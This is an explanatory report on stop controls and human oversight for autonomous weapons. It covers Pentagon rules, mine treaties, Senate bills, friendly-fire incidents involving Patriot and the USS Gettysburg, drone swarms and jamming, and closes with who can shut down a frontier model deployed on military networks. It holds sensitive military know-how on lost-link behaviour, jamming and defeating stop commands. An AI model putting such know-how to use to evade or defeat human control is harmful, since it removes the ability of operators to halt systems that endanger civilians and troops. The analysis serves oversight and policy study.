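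One such rule is an automatic limit. The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. For example, a drone sent to search one valley for half an hour must not move on to the next valley by itself.

This limit has an advantage over a stop button because it does not depend on anyone noticing a fault. But it works only if the weapon can detect that it has reached a limit. A drone that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle will not break off its attack if it is within its permitted area and time.

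The other requirement is that the controls show the weapon's status clearly and give trained operators "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate its functions. The directive does not specify that these procedures must work after launch. Only an "operator-supervised" weapon must, by definition, let its operator intervene and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The department may also field autonomous weapons without that supervision, so the directive does not guarantee that an operator can stop an attack in progress.

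The 2023 version requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons stay within their limits, whereas the 2012 version required them to "ensure" it. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, calls this a softer requirement. He also points out that the 2023 version added the limit on area, while the earlier one covered only time. The new wording is arguably more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but it also makes it harder to show that a failed weapon should never have passed.

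Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that operators have clear deactivation procedures and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Weapons that do not need this review include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. In 2023 the publication reported that it was unclear whether any had gone through it since.

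The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. A language model that suggests targets to a staff officer probably falls outside it unless the model is part of a weapon system. The department's only general stopping rule for a model outside the directive is the "governable" principle.

### When the operator loses contact

Lost-link behaviour is what a remote system is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator. Many civilian drones return to their launch point or land. A weapon needs such a rule even more, because its operator cannot stop it by radio once an enemy jams the link.

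The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. If communications were degraded or lost, such a weapon was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version dropped the rule.

The directive still provides some indirect protection. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when jammed would also count as autonomous, so it would normally need senior approval. However, the directive does not require a weapon that loses contact to return, land or disarm itself.

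Armed forces have a strong reason not to want such a requirement. If a weapon aborts its mission whenever it loses its signal, an enemy can defeat it by jamming that signal. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Russian V2U, a drone that can operate without a radio link and can reportedly find and attack targets by itself.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

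The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2026 defence authorisation act, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It may include a classified annex.

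President Trump then ordered an update of the directive itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. According to Just Security, the update was still pending in July, so the duties described here are those in the 2023 version.

The memorandum did not repeal the "governable" principle by name, but it required agencies to bring all relevant policies into line with its own. Under the memorandum, AI for national security must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Unlike the 2020 principle, this definition does not mention deactivation. Corrective action could include deactivation, but an official could also satisfy the definition by adjusting a system while it runs.

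The memorandum is much stricter about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, says the provision on contracts is largely a response to the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum thus made the Pentagon's objection to a supplier shutdown policy for the intelligence agencies too.

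CFR also observes that the memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the memorandum of paying only lip service to constitutional rights. The memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a soldier or civilian harmed by an uncontrollable system could not sue under it.

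### Mines that must stop working by themselves

A landmine is a very simple autonomous weapon. Once armed, it attacks whatever sets it off, and its owner may be hundreds of kilometres away or no longer alive. A stop button would be useless, so the law requires many mines to stop working by themselves.

The rules are in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. States adopted the amended protocol in 1996, and it took effect in December 1998. The United States, Russia and China are all parties.

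The protocol requires two mechanisms in anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. The first, self-destruction, automatically blows up the mine. The second, self-deactivation, is a backup if the mine fails to self-destruct, and disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, permanently runs out.

Under paragraph 3 of the protocol's Technical Annex, at least 90% of activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days of being laid, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain unexploded after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120 days.

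If the two mechanisms fail independently and one mine in ten fails to explode, the backup can fail to deactivate at most one in a hundred of the remaining mines to meet these figures, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If a common cause such as extreme cold can disable both mechanisms, each has to be more reliable than this.

The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand, unless soldiers fence, mark and monitor the minefield to keep civilians out. Under the protocol, human supervision can therefore replace an automatic stop. Scattered anti-vehicle mines must have a self-destruction or similar mechanism, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible". States could postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years.

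Most states have gone further and banned anti-personnel mines altogether under the 1997 Ottawa Convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left it in the winter of 2025–26, which makes the limits in Amended Protocol II more important for them.

The protocol is a useful precedent because governments accepted exact numbers for a weapon they wanted to keep. It also defines a safe state, in which the mine has exploded or can no longer function as a mine. An unexploded mine still contains explosives, so this state is only relatively safe.

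The comparison with AI has limits. A mine's battery runs down regardless of what the mine has detected, whereas software can be wrong about where it is, how long it has been flying or whether a target has surrendered. A time limit also doesn't stop a mine from harming the wrong person before the limit expires. The mine rules are a better model for limiting how long an autonomous weapon stays active than for getting it to recognise a mistake. The United States made the connection in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which listed self-destruction and self-deactivation among the humanitarian benefits of autonomy.

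### Bills in the US Senate

Two pending Senate bills would turn some of the Pentagon's rules into law. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the more detailed one, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), on 8 June 2026. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to propose, prioritise or attack targets.

For each attack or class of attacks, the secretary of defense would have to ensure that a "designated commander" is accountable and exercises ultimate control over the use of force. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a general in charge of a whole region, who would rarely be watching when a drone malfunctions. The definition makes it harder to blame a junior operator for a bad system, but it does little to give the stop decision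 to the person best placed to make it.

A weapon that could not stay within its limits on time, area and targets would have to stop the attack until both an operator and a commander had evaluated the problem. Under the directive, the weapon may instead ask the operator for input and continue. Operators would also need clear procedures to "terminate, and disable all weapon system functions", which is broader than the directive's wording on deactivation.

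Schiff's bill would restore the lost-communications rule and extend it to autonomous weapons. An armed drone that lost contact could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. But the bill allows operators to select "general classes" of targets. If an operator had selected all tanks of a certain model before launch, the drone could arguably keep searching for and attacking them after losing contact. A court or the department would have to decide whether such a choice counts as selecting a target.

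The other bill is much more likely to become law, because it is part of the defence authorisation that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The committee reported it to the full Senate on 15 June as the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

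According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human supervision, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to keep records of how they selected targets. The "or" between intervention and termination raises the same doubt as the "or" in Article 14 of the AI Act.

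The committee's text would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Schiff's bill proposes a similar repository. These records could show whether stop controls work in practice, which reviewers can only predict before fielding. At the same time, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

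The House bill separately requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers must agree on one text before any of this becomes law.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

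A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the same convention that contains the mine rules. The 2025 version of the chair's draft, known as the "rolling text", would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use of these weapons, and measures such as limits on target types and on the duration and area of an operation. These limits resemble those in Directive 3000.09. The draft has no equivalent of the 30-day and 120-day limits for mines.

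The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports growing calls from states and campaign groups to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary-general had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but the talks had not produced one by July of that year. Just Security attributes this partly to disagreement over what counts as such a weapon. The group also works by consensus, so a single military power can block a strict rule on stopping. Even if governments adopted the draft as a treaty, it would bind only the states that joined.

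### How the military rules compare with Article 14

On paper, the "governable" principle is broader than the AI Act's stop-button requirement because it applies to all of the Pentagon's AI, not only to high-risk uses. The two differ more in who checks compliance and what happens when a system fails to comply.

| Rule | Who verifies compliance | What the public can see | What can follow a breach |
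|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | The provider or an independent body, depending on the system; national authorities can inspect | For most listed uses, an entry in an EU database | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, withdrawal or recall |
| Directive 3000.09 | Officials and testers within the department | The directive, but normally not the reviews | Refusal to approve the weapon, or discipline within the department |
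| NATO principle and Political Declaration | Each government | The commitment, and whatever a government chooses to publish | Criticism from other governments |
| Amended Protocol II | Each government | Some of the annual reports that governments exchange | State responsibility under international law, and prosecution of people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of it |

The military checks may well be technically tougher than the civil ones. For many high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, the AI Act lets a provider assess its own product. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and further tests when the software changes. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is within the department but does not develop weapons, is responsible for part of this work. The Senate committee wants to rely on the office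 more, but the Arms Control Association reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The public would not see the results of a stop test under Article 14 either, because technical documentation stays confidential. However, an authority outside the company can demand the documents and order a faulty product off the market. Congress can demand information from the Pentagon and withhold money, but it does not inspect individual weapons before soldiers use them.

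### Whether weapons reviews and command responsibility are enough

Defenders of the present system argue that legal reviews and the chain of command already serve the same purpose as a stop-button law. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether its use would be unlawful. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want weapons they can control, since a weapon that exceeds its limits may attack their own troops.

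However, a legal review checks whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and no general rule of war prohibits a weapon just because nobody can stop it after launch. Soldiers cannot recall an artillery shell, but they may lawfully fire one if they have good reason to expect it to hit a military target. A reviewer could therefore approve an autonomous weapon that its operator cannot stop, provided its limits made its effects predictable enough. Armed forces also have less self-interest in preventing a malfunction that would endanger only civilians.

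Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit malfunctions well, because a drone is not a subordinate and its error is not in itself a crime. In an example from Just Security, a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and the drones search the area for them one by one. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Designating a commander, as Schiff proposes, would answer that question in advance, at least on paper.

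Critics object that officials can waive or rewrite the internal rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) faulted the revised directive for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. The waiver suspends only the senior reviews, not the duty to design weapons that respect their limits. But without a review, nobody outside the programme has to confirm that the weapon does so, and a new weapon is likely to be least tested when it is urgently needed in wartime.

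The lost-communications rule supports the complaint about rewriting, because it applied for a decade and then disappeared in a revision that needed no vote in Congress. Some limits are even easier to remove because they exist only in operating procedures. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission on its own, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. If that procedure changed, the same drone could attack autonomously, though it would then need senior approval under the directive unless an exemption or waiver applied.

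The Senate committee proposes writing the reviews into law, which would prevent a secretary from abolishing them unilaterally. Schiff's bill would also tie weapons to the 2020 principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, and require the department to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. Neither measure would make the results of individual reviews public.

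## Applying the EU stop button to a weapon

The AI Act's stop-button duty, Article 14(4)(e), does not cover weapons. If lawmakers extended it to them, a manufacturer would have to let the person overseeing a weapon intervene in its operation, or interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. This could work for a drone that attacks one target while its operator watches. It is harder for a missile-defence battery, because halting one can lead to the deaths of the people it protects. It is also harder for a swarm of drones, because some of them may never receive the stop signal.

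### Person, control, halt and safe state

The duty depends on a person who is able to intervene. For a weapon, that person needs enough training to recognise a mistake and the authority to stop an attack without asking anyone. A junior soldier watching a drone's video may have the best view of the target but believe that only an officer can call off the strike. The army, as the deployer, would have to settle who has that authority before the mission.

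Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use", and a missile is still in use after launch. Read literally, the article would require a control that works in flight. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require this of every autonomous weapon. A manufacturer whose missile has no radio receiver would have to argue that a stop in flight was not "appropriate and proportionate".

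A weapon in the air falls if it stops moving, so for weapons a halt has to mean ending the attack. The weapon must stop pursuing its target, stop firing and accept no new target.

The safe state is the hardest element to transfer, because lawmakers would have to specify whose safety counts. If an operator calls off a strike on a tank, the tank may go on to kill the operator's own troops. The simplest rule would count only dangers from the weapon itself. A halted weapon would then be in a safe state if it attacked nobody and created no avoidable danger to civilians or friendly forces. Danger from the enemy would still be a good reason not to press the button, but it would not affect how engineers design the halt.

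### A loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles until it has a target, then dives on it and explodes. At least one manufacturer, the American company AeroVironment, already sells one with a stop control. According to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), operators of its Switchblade must confirm the target before the weapon arms, and a "wave-off" feature lets them cancel an attack seconds before impact and attack again later. AeroVironment advertises the feature as a way to avoid unintended damage, so armies evidently see some value in being able to stop a weapon.

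Cutting the munition's power, as in a category 0 stop, would drop a live warhead near the target. A wave-off sends it back into the air instead, but only for as long as its battery lasts, about 20 minutes for the smaller model. *AeroVironment Switchblade*, a technical profile of the weapon, describes destroying that model in flight if the battery is running out and no target has appeared. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* reports that a crew can also recover a Switchblade after calling it off.

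The munition is therefore in a safe state only when it has been disarmed and returned to its crew, or destroyed over empty ground. Circling is only a step towards that state. A halt endangers anyone where the munition comes down, the soldiers who have to handle an unexploded warhead, and the troops who requested the strike.

Some illustrative numbers show how little time the operator has. Suppose the munition dives the last 2 km at 100 metres per second, so that it hits the target after 20 seconds. The operator needs 9 seconds to notice a problem, decide to stop and send the command, and the munition needs another 300 metres to turn away. The shortest distance at which the operator can still begin is

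speed × reaction time + turning distance = 100 × 9 + 300 = 1,200 metres.

The munition covers 1,200 metres in 12 seconds, so the operator can prevent the strike only if the problem becomes visible in the first 8 seconds of the dive. If a child runs out of a house after the munition has covered 1,000 metres, the operator will see the child but press the button too late.

These numbers are consistent with a manufacturer's promise that operators can cancel an attack a few seconds before impact. In the example, the command must reach the munition at least 3 seconds before impact, which is the deadline the promise describes. The operator has to notice the problem 9 seconds before that deadline.

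A slower weapon gives the operator more time. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2* lists a sprint speed of 185 km/h, or about 51 metres per second, although a dive may be faster. At that speed, with the other assumptions unchanged, the weapon would cover the 2 km in 39 seconds, and the operator would have the first 24 seconds to spot a problem.

A faster link would shorten the distance only modestly. If sending the command accounts for 2 of the 9 seconds and engineers cut this to 0.2 seconds, the 1,200 metres shrink to 1,020. Even an instantaneous link would leave 1,000 metres, because the operator still needs 7 seconds to notice and decide. The link matters more for the video it carries, because an operator whose picture freezes has nothing to react to. Warrior Maven quotes an account of the Switchblade in Ukraine that describes the video link as critical, both for the operator's view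 and for targeting.

Limits set before launch remove the human delay, but only for errors that the munition can detect. Suppose the operator has confined it to one side of a river and the target drives across a bridge when the munition is 600 metres away. The operator could no longer react in time, but the munition could turn away by itself, because it needs only 300 metres and a moment to compute its position. A time limit also restricts how far a lost munition can stray. The Block 2 can circle for at least 50 minutes at 113 km/h, long enough to fly about 94 km. A ten-minute limit would reduce that to about 19 km. Neither limit would protect the child, who is inside the permitted area.

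Lost-link behaviour is what a munition is programmed to do if contact with the operator fails during the dive. A munition programmed to continue will hit its target even though the operator can no longer call off the strike. Programming it to turn away instead means that a lost link is never taken as approval to strike. This rule need not apply in the last 300 metres, where the munition could not turn away in time even if it received a command.

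All these calculations assume that the operator judges the target independently. The Block 2's software detects and classifies people, vehicles, aircraft and ships by itself. Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions set problematic precedents for human control over the use of force, and call for legally binding rules. A stop button would address only part of their concern, because an operator who trusts the software's label for a target has little reason to press the button.

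### A missile-defence battery

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose batteries track aircraft and missiles by radar and fire interceptor missiles at those they classify as hostile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Patriot therefore had a human overseer and a stop control, much as Article 14 would require, when it shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its software followed programmed rules and might not count as AI under the Act, but its crews faced the same problem as the overseers of an AI system.

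On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the official inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The jet's automatic identification signal had failed without its crew knowing, and the battery lacked the codes for a second kind of signal. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could see less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have.

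The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short pause might have saved the aircraft, but the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, they could have been killed while they waited. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

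After this accident, commanders introduced a partial stop. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone switched it back to ready. Hawley describes how this stop failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

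When the emergency stop on a well-designed machine is released, the machine stays off until someone gives a separate start command. The Patriot's standby setting lacked this separation, since the order that ended standby also permitted the system to fire. A rewritten Article 14 should require one action to release the stop and another to resume the attack.

Checking with a second battery would not necessarily have prevented the accident. According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile, seconds after the first. Two sensors of the same type can share a fault, so an overseer needs information from a different source. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and doubts the crew ever knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

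A more recent case shows that people can be slow to use a stop even after being told of the mistake. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on an American jet returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The crew ejected and survived. Within about a minute the ship fired at a second jet, and the missile passed just behind it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which quotes the Navy's investigation, reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer responsible did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

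To prevent the second shot, someone would have had to recognise the error and pass on an order within about a minute. The ship's identification system and data link were faulty, and people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also lists as causes a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up when a superior is making a mistake. Article 14 accepts "a similar procedure" in place of a button, and a spoken cease-fire order would presumably qualify. But an order passed through several people is slow, and any of them may fail to hear it.

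### Halting a defence that people depend on

Military officers can fairly object that halting a defence may kill more people than a malfunction would. In the 2003 war, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that none of the nine caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. The two mistaken Patriot shots killed three airmen, but a single missile hitting a crowded camp could have killed many more.

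The danger of a halt depends on when it happens. If the nine missiles had arrived at random times during the 30-day campaign, a ten-minute halt of every battery would have coincided with one of them only about once in 480 attempts. But missiles often arrive in groups, and a crew is most likely to see a doubtful track and want a halt during an attack. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Gettysburg's strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the ship's mistake.

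Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. The two mistaken shots amount to only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but as Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a system that rarely makes mistakes will be wrong a large share of the times it fires.

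The best answer to the objection is a halt that leaves most of the defence working. The safe state for a battery under attack is one in which the radar keeps tracking, the crew keeps receiving warnings, and the launchers fire only on a person's command. Any interceptor already in flight would need a separate abort command, preferably one that destroys it where the debris will not hit anyone.

Manual control is a realistic fallback against aircraft, but much less so against ballistic missiles. Hawley considers missile engagements too complex and brief for a person to take part in directly. After the second accident, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. In his view this effectively took Patriot out of combat, because permission would often have come too late. No more ballistic missiles needed intercepting,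 which he attributes to luck.

Engineers could therefore let crews stop automatic fire against one class of target and leave it on against others. This option would probably not have saved either aircraft in 2003. The crew themselves launched the missile at the Tornado, and the system misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so automatic fire against it would have stayed on. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, which gave operators few such choices. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control of the system's major actions.

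### A swarm of drones

One person cannot watch every drone in a large swarm. An operator who watches the video from each of 50 drones for two seconds needs 100 seconds to see them all, five times as long as the dive in the earlier example. The software would have to direct the operator to doubtful cases, and the operator would miss any error the software missed.

The stop signal must also reach every drone. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each of the 50 drones has an independent 98% chance of receiving it. The chance that all of them do is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. On average one drone misses the signal and continues its attack. Sending the signal again helps a great deal, provided that each attempt is independent of the others:

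| Chance that one drone receives one signal | All 50 stop after one signal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 98% | 36% | 98% | 99.96% |

A faster link helps more with a group of drones than with a single munition, because it leaves time to repeat the stop command. But the failures are unlikely to be independent, because a hill that blocks the signal to three drones will probably block the next signal too. The drones could relay the command to one another to get it around the hill, and each could report back that it has stopped. If a drone did not report back, the operator would still not know whether it had stopped, since its transmitter might have failed.

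Limits set in advance cap the damage. If every drone must end its mission 15 minutes after launch and the operator sends a stop signal after five, a drone that misses the signal can remain dangerous for at most ten more minutes. An area limit keeps it away from the next village during that time.

Lost-link behaviour could also be used to stop a swarm, if each drone needed a regular signal to continue. For example, the operator's station might send a signal every second, and a drone would halt if it missed five in a row. To stop the swarm, the operator would end the signal, and every drone would halt within about five seconds without having to receive a command. If each signal independently has a 2% chance of being missed, the chance of a drone missing five particular signals in a row by accident is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. This design is the most reliable way to stop a whole swarm,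 but an enemy could also stop the swarm by jamming the signal.

If all 50 drones switched off, they would fall on whoever was below, with their explosives on board. Hovering would be little better, since their batteries would run out at about the same time and they would fall then. A safer sequence would end the attacks, move the drones apart to avoid collisions, and bring them down in a place chosen before launch, where they would disarm or destroy themselves. The place must be empty, and soldiers must be able to keep civilians away from any drone that fails to disarm.

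Stopping only one drone in a swarm of 50 can also be dangerous, because the software may be designed to pass a lost drone's task to another. If the operator stops a drone because it is attacking a bus, the swarm might send a replacement to attack the same bus. The stop command would therefore have to cancel the target for the whole swarm. The operator also needs to be able to stop one drone without stopping the other 49, because troops under fire may be relying on them.

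### Enemy interference

Makers of civilian machines rarely have to consider someone who wants to press the emergency stop at the worst moment. An enemy who could send a false stop command to a missile-defence battery could disable it without destroying it. Armed forces might reasonably refuse any remote stop that lacked protection against false commands.

The usual protection is authentication, in which the operator's station and the weapon share a secret key. The station uses the key to compute a code from each command and a running number, and attaches the code to the command. The weapon repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ or the number has already appeared, which prevents an enemy from forging commands or replaying old ones. Each drone should have its own key so that an enemy who captures one cannot stop the others. For a battery, a local switch inside a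 guarded vehicle avoids most of the problem.

Authentication cannot prevent jamming, in which the enemy drowns out the signal with noise. The jammer is often closer to the munition than the operator is, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator is 100 km from the munition, the jammer is 1 km away, and both transmit with equal power and similar antennas, the munition receives the jammer's signal 10,000 times more strongly. Using directional antennas and changing frequency often reduce the jammer's advantage, but designers still cannot rely on the link staying open.

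An enemy can use jamming to defeat a weapon that aborts when it loses contact with its operator, but if the weapon continues instead, nobody can correct its mistakes. A possible compromise is to let the weapon attack only a target that the operator has already confirmed, and only for a short time. For example, a munition could finish its dive on a tank the operator had approved 15 seconds earlier but could not look for another one. This would protect bystanders less than aborting would.

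The best default also depends on the weapon. An attacking munition or swarm should usually abort, because the army can try again. A defence battery that loses contact with headquarters may be the only protection for the people behind it, so it should fall back on its own crew, who can still authorise each shot. The army must give that crew the information they need. The Tornado accident happened at a battery with poor communications whose crew were making decisions on their own.

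### Combat too fast for a person to stop

Some engagements end before anyone could press a stop button. Hawley, who is generally sceptical of automatic fire, accepts that it is needed against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people approving or checking every shot could be overwhelmed. A rule requiring that a person be able to stop each shot would either ban such defences or encourage armies to pretend that a person at a console was in control. Hawley reports that developers of air-defence systems have long claimed to meet the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" when there was little more than "a warm body" at the station.

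People can still control such a system by deciding in advance what it may do. A commander could allow automatic fire for 20 minutes, against ballistic missiles only, within an area that friendly aircraft have been told to avoid, and with a maximum number of shots. When the system reached any of these limits, it would return to firing only on command. A limit of one or two shots would be suitable when many friendly aircraft are nearby, because the crew would have to check before firing again. The same limit could be fatal during a large attack, so the commander must be able to change it as the threat changes.

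However, limits do not prevent errors within them. An aircraft that strays into the forbidden area with a broken identification signal may still be shot down. If a person would have time to prevent this, the weapon should have a stop control as well as limits. If the manufacturer says nobody would have time, it should have to show how much time there is. Otherwise, "machine speed" would become an excuse for leaving out a control that could have worked.

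### What would carry over and what would need rewriting

Article 14's requirements for human overseers would apply to weapons almost unchanged. Overseers of weapons also need to understand what the system can and cannot do, avoid relying on it too much, and be able to override it. Hawley reports that tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles well before 2003, but the crews' training did not cover this. A duty to make overseers aware of a system's limits addresses this failure. The deployer's duty to assign competent overseers would matter even more because, as Hawley puts it, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

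The phrase "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" could also stay, because it is broad enough to include a wave-off, a switch that blocks the launchers, and the end of a "continue" signal.

Lawmakers would have to rewrite the choice between intervening in a system's operation and interrupting it. An operator who can adjust a weapon's attack still needs to be able to end it, so the text should require a way to interrupt the attack wherever that is physically possible. The manufacturer should have to state the last moment at which a stop command still works, based on both the speed of the link and tests with ordinary operators. For a swarm, the manufacturer should also state how likely the command is to reach every drone, including when an enemy is jamming the signal.

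The phrase "halt in a safe state" needs the most revision. The text would have to define a halt as the end of the attack and require the manufacturer to describe the safe state for each phase of use, since a munition's safe state is different on its launcher, in the air and in its final dive. For defensive weapons, the text should allow a partial halt that leaves the radar and human-authorised fire available.

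Finally, the article would need rules that a recruitment tool or a medical device rarely needs. These would cover what the weapon does when it loses contact, how it recognises a genuine stop command, and which limits apply when there is no time for anyone to stop it. They should also require a separate command to resume an attack after someone releases the stop.

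## Applying a model shutdown to a model in military service

SB 1047, California's November 2026 proposals and H.R. 9917 put the duty to stop a model on the company that develops or hosts it. Suppose an American command uses a frontier model to sort intelligence reports and plan supply convoys. If the model runs on the developer's own service, the developer can shut it down. On a classified network, only the armed forces or a contractor working inside the network can, and at a forward base only the unit itself can. None of the three texts could compel the armed forces to act.

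### Four places where the model might run

When a military command uses the model through the ordinary commercial service, its staff officers log in over the internet and use it for unclassified work. The developer controls the software that runs the model, so it can close the command's accounts or withdraw the model from all users.

A government cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company sets aside for government customers. The cloud company often runs the model there itself, using weights from the developer. Amazon, for example, tells customers of its Bedrock service that developers have no access to the accounts in which their models run. A developer that wants to stop a copy running there has to ask the cloud company to shut it down.

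The classified networks considered here have no connection to the internet. Someone carries in each version of the model's weights after a security inspection, or sends it through a device that lets data travel only inwards. The data centre may belong to the military or to a cloud company whose staff hold security clearances. The developer normally receives no signal from the model once it is inside.

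A unit in a vehicle or at a forward base may need its own copy of the model because an enemy can jam its communications. Its power supply limits how large a model it can run. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, enough for many large models, draws up to about 10 kilowatts. A base with a generator can supply that, but a vehicle will more often carry a smaller model, which may have cost too little to train for any of the American texts to cover it.

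Contracts differ, so the table assumes a common division of work. The developer runs the commercial service on rented machines, the cloud company hosts the model in the government region and on the classified network, and the military unit runs its own copy. Confirming a stop requires evidence that no copy is still running, and unanswered requests alone are not enough to show that.

| Placement and action | Developer | Cloud operator | Military |
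|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service: stop inference | Yes | Yes, by switching off the rented machines | No |
| Commercial service: cut off users | Yes | Only all of them at once | Only its own |
| Commercial service: confirm the stop | Yes | Yes, for its own machines | No |
| Government region: stop inference | Only by asking the operator | Yes | Only by asking the operator |
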